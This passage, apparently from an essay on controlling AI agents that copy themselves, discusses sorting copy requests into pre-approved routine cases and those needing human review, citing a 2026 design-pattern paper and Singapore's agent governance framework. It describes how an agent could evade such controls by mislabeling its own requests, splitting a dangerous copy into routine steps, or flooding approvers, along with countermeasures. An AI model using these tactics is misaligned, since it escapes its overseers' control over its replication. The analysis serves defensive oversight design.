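- they would leave the machines the company has approved.

If eight of the 400 daily requests qualify, reviewing them takes 80 minutes, or 160 with a second approver. The other 392 can run under a policy that somebody has approved in advance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents' actions in general, in which software blocks an action, allows it or sends it to a person, depending on how reversible it is and how much damage it could do. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents reserves human approval for cases such as high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions.

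Blycha and colleagues could accept most of this, because their policy can require further approval for some copies. The remaining disagreement is about how much the policy should settle in advance. A policy that allows "up to five instances in this account until Friday" can be an informed approval of those instances, but one that lets an agent copy itself whenever this seems useful leaves the judgement to the agent, regardless of what the policy's author intended.

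An agent could try to manipulate this sorting. It must not classify its own requests, because a misleading label would be as useful to it as a misleading prompt. It could also split one dangerous copy into several routine steps, like the four requests spread from Monday to Thursday, so the software has to assess the steps together. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a written policy can't constrain anything its author left out. A cautious company would have a person review any copy that the policy doesn't clearly cover.

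The company can also reduce the number of full reviews by making copies easier to undo. If every copy's credentials expire after an hour and the copy can't renew them, some copies that would have needed ten minutes of attention can join the routine group. An agent may respond by making more requests than its approvers can handle. Blycha and colleagues would then suspend copying until the responsible person had caught up, so flooding the approver with requests would slow the agent down. They concede that none of this would stop someone from running an open-weight model on their own hardware with no approval step.
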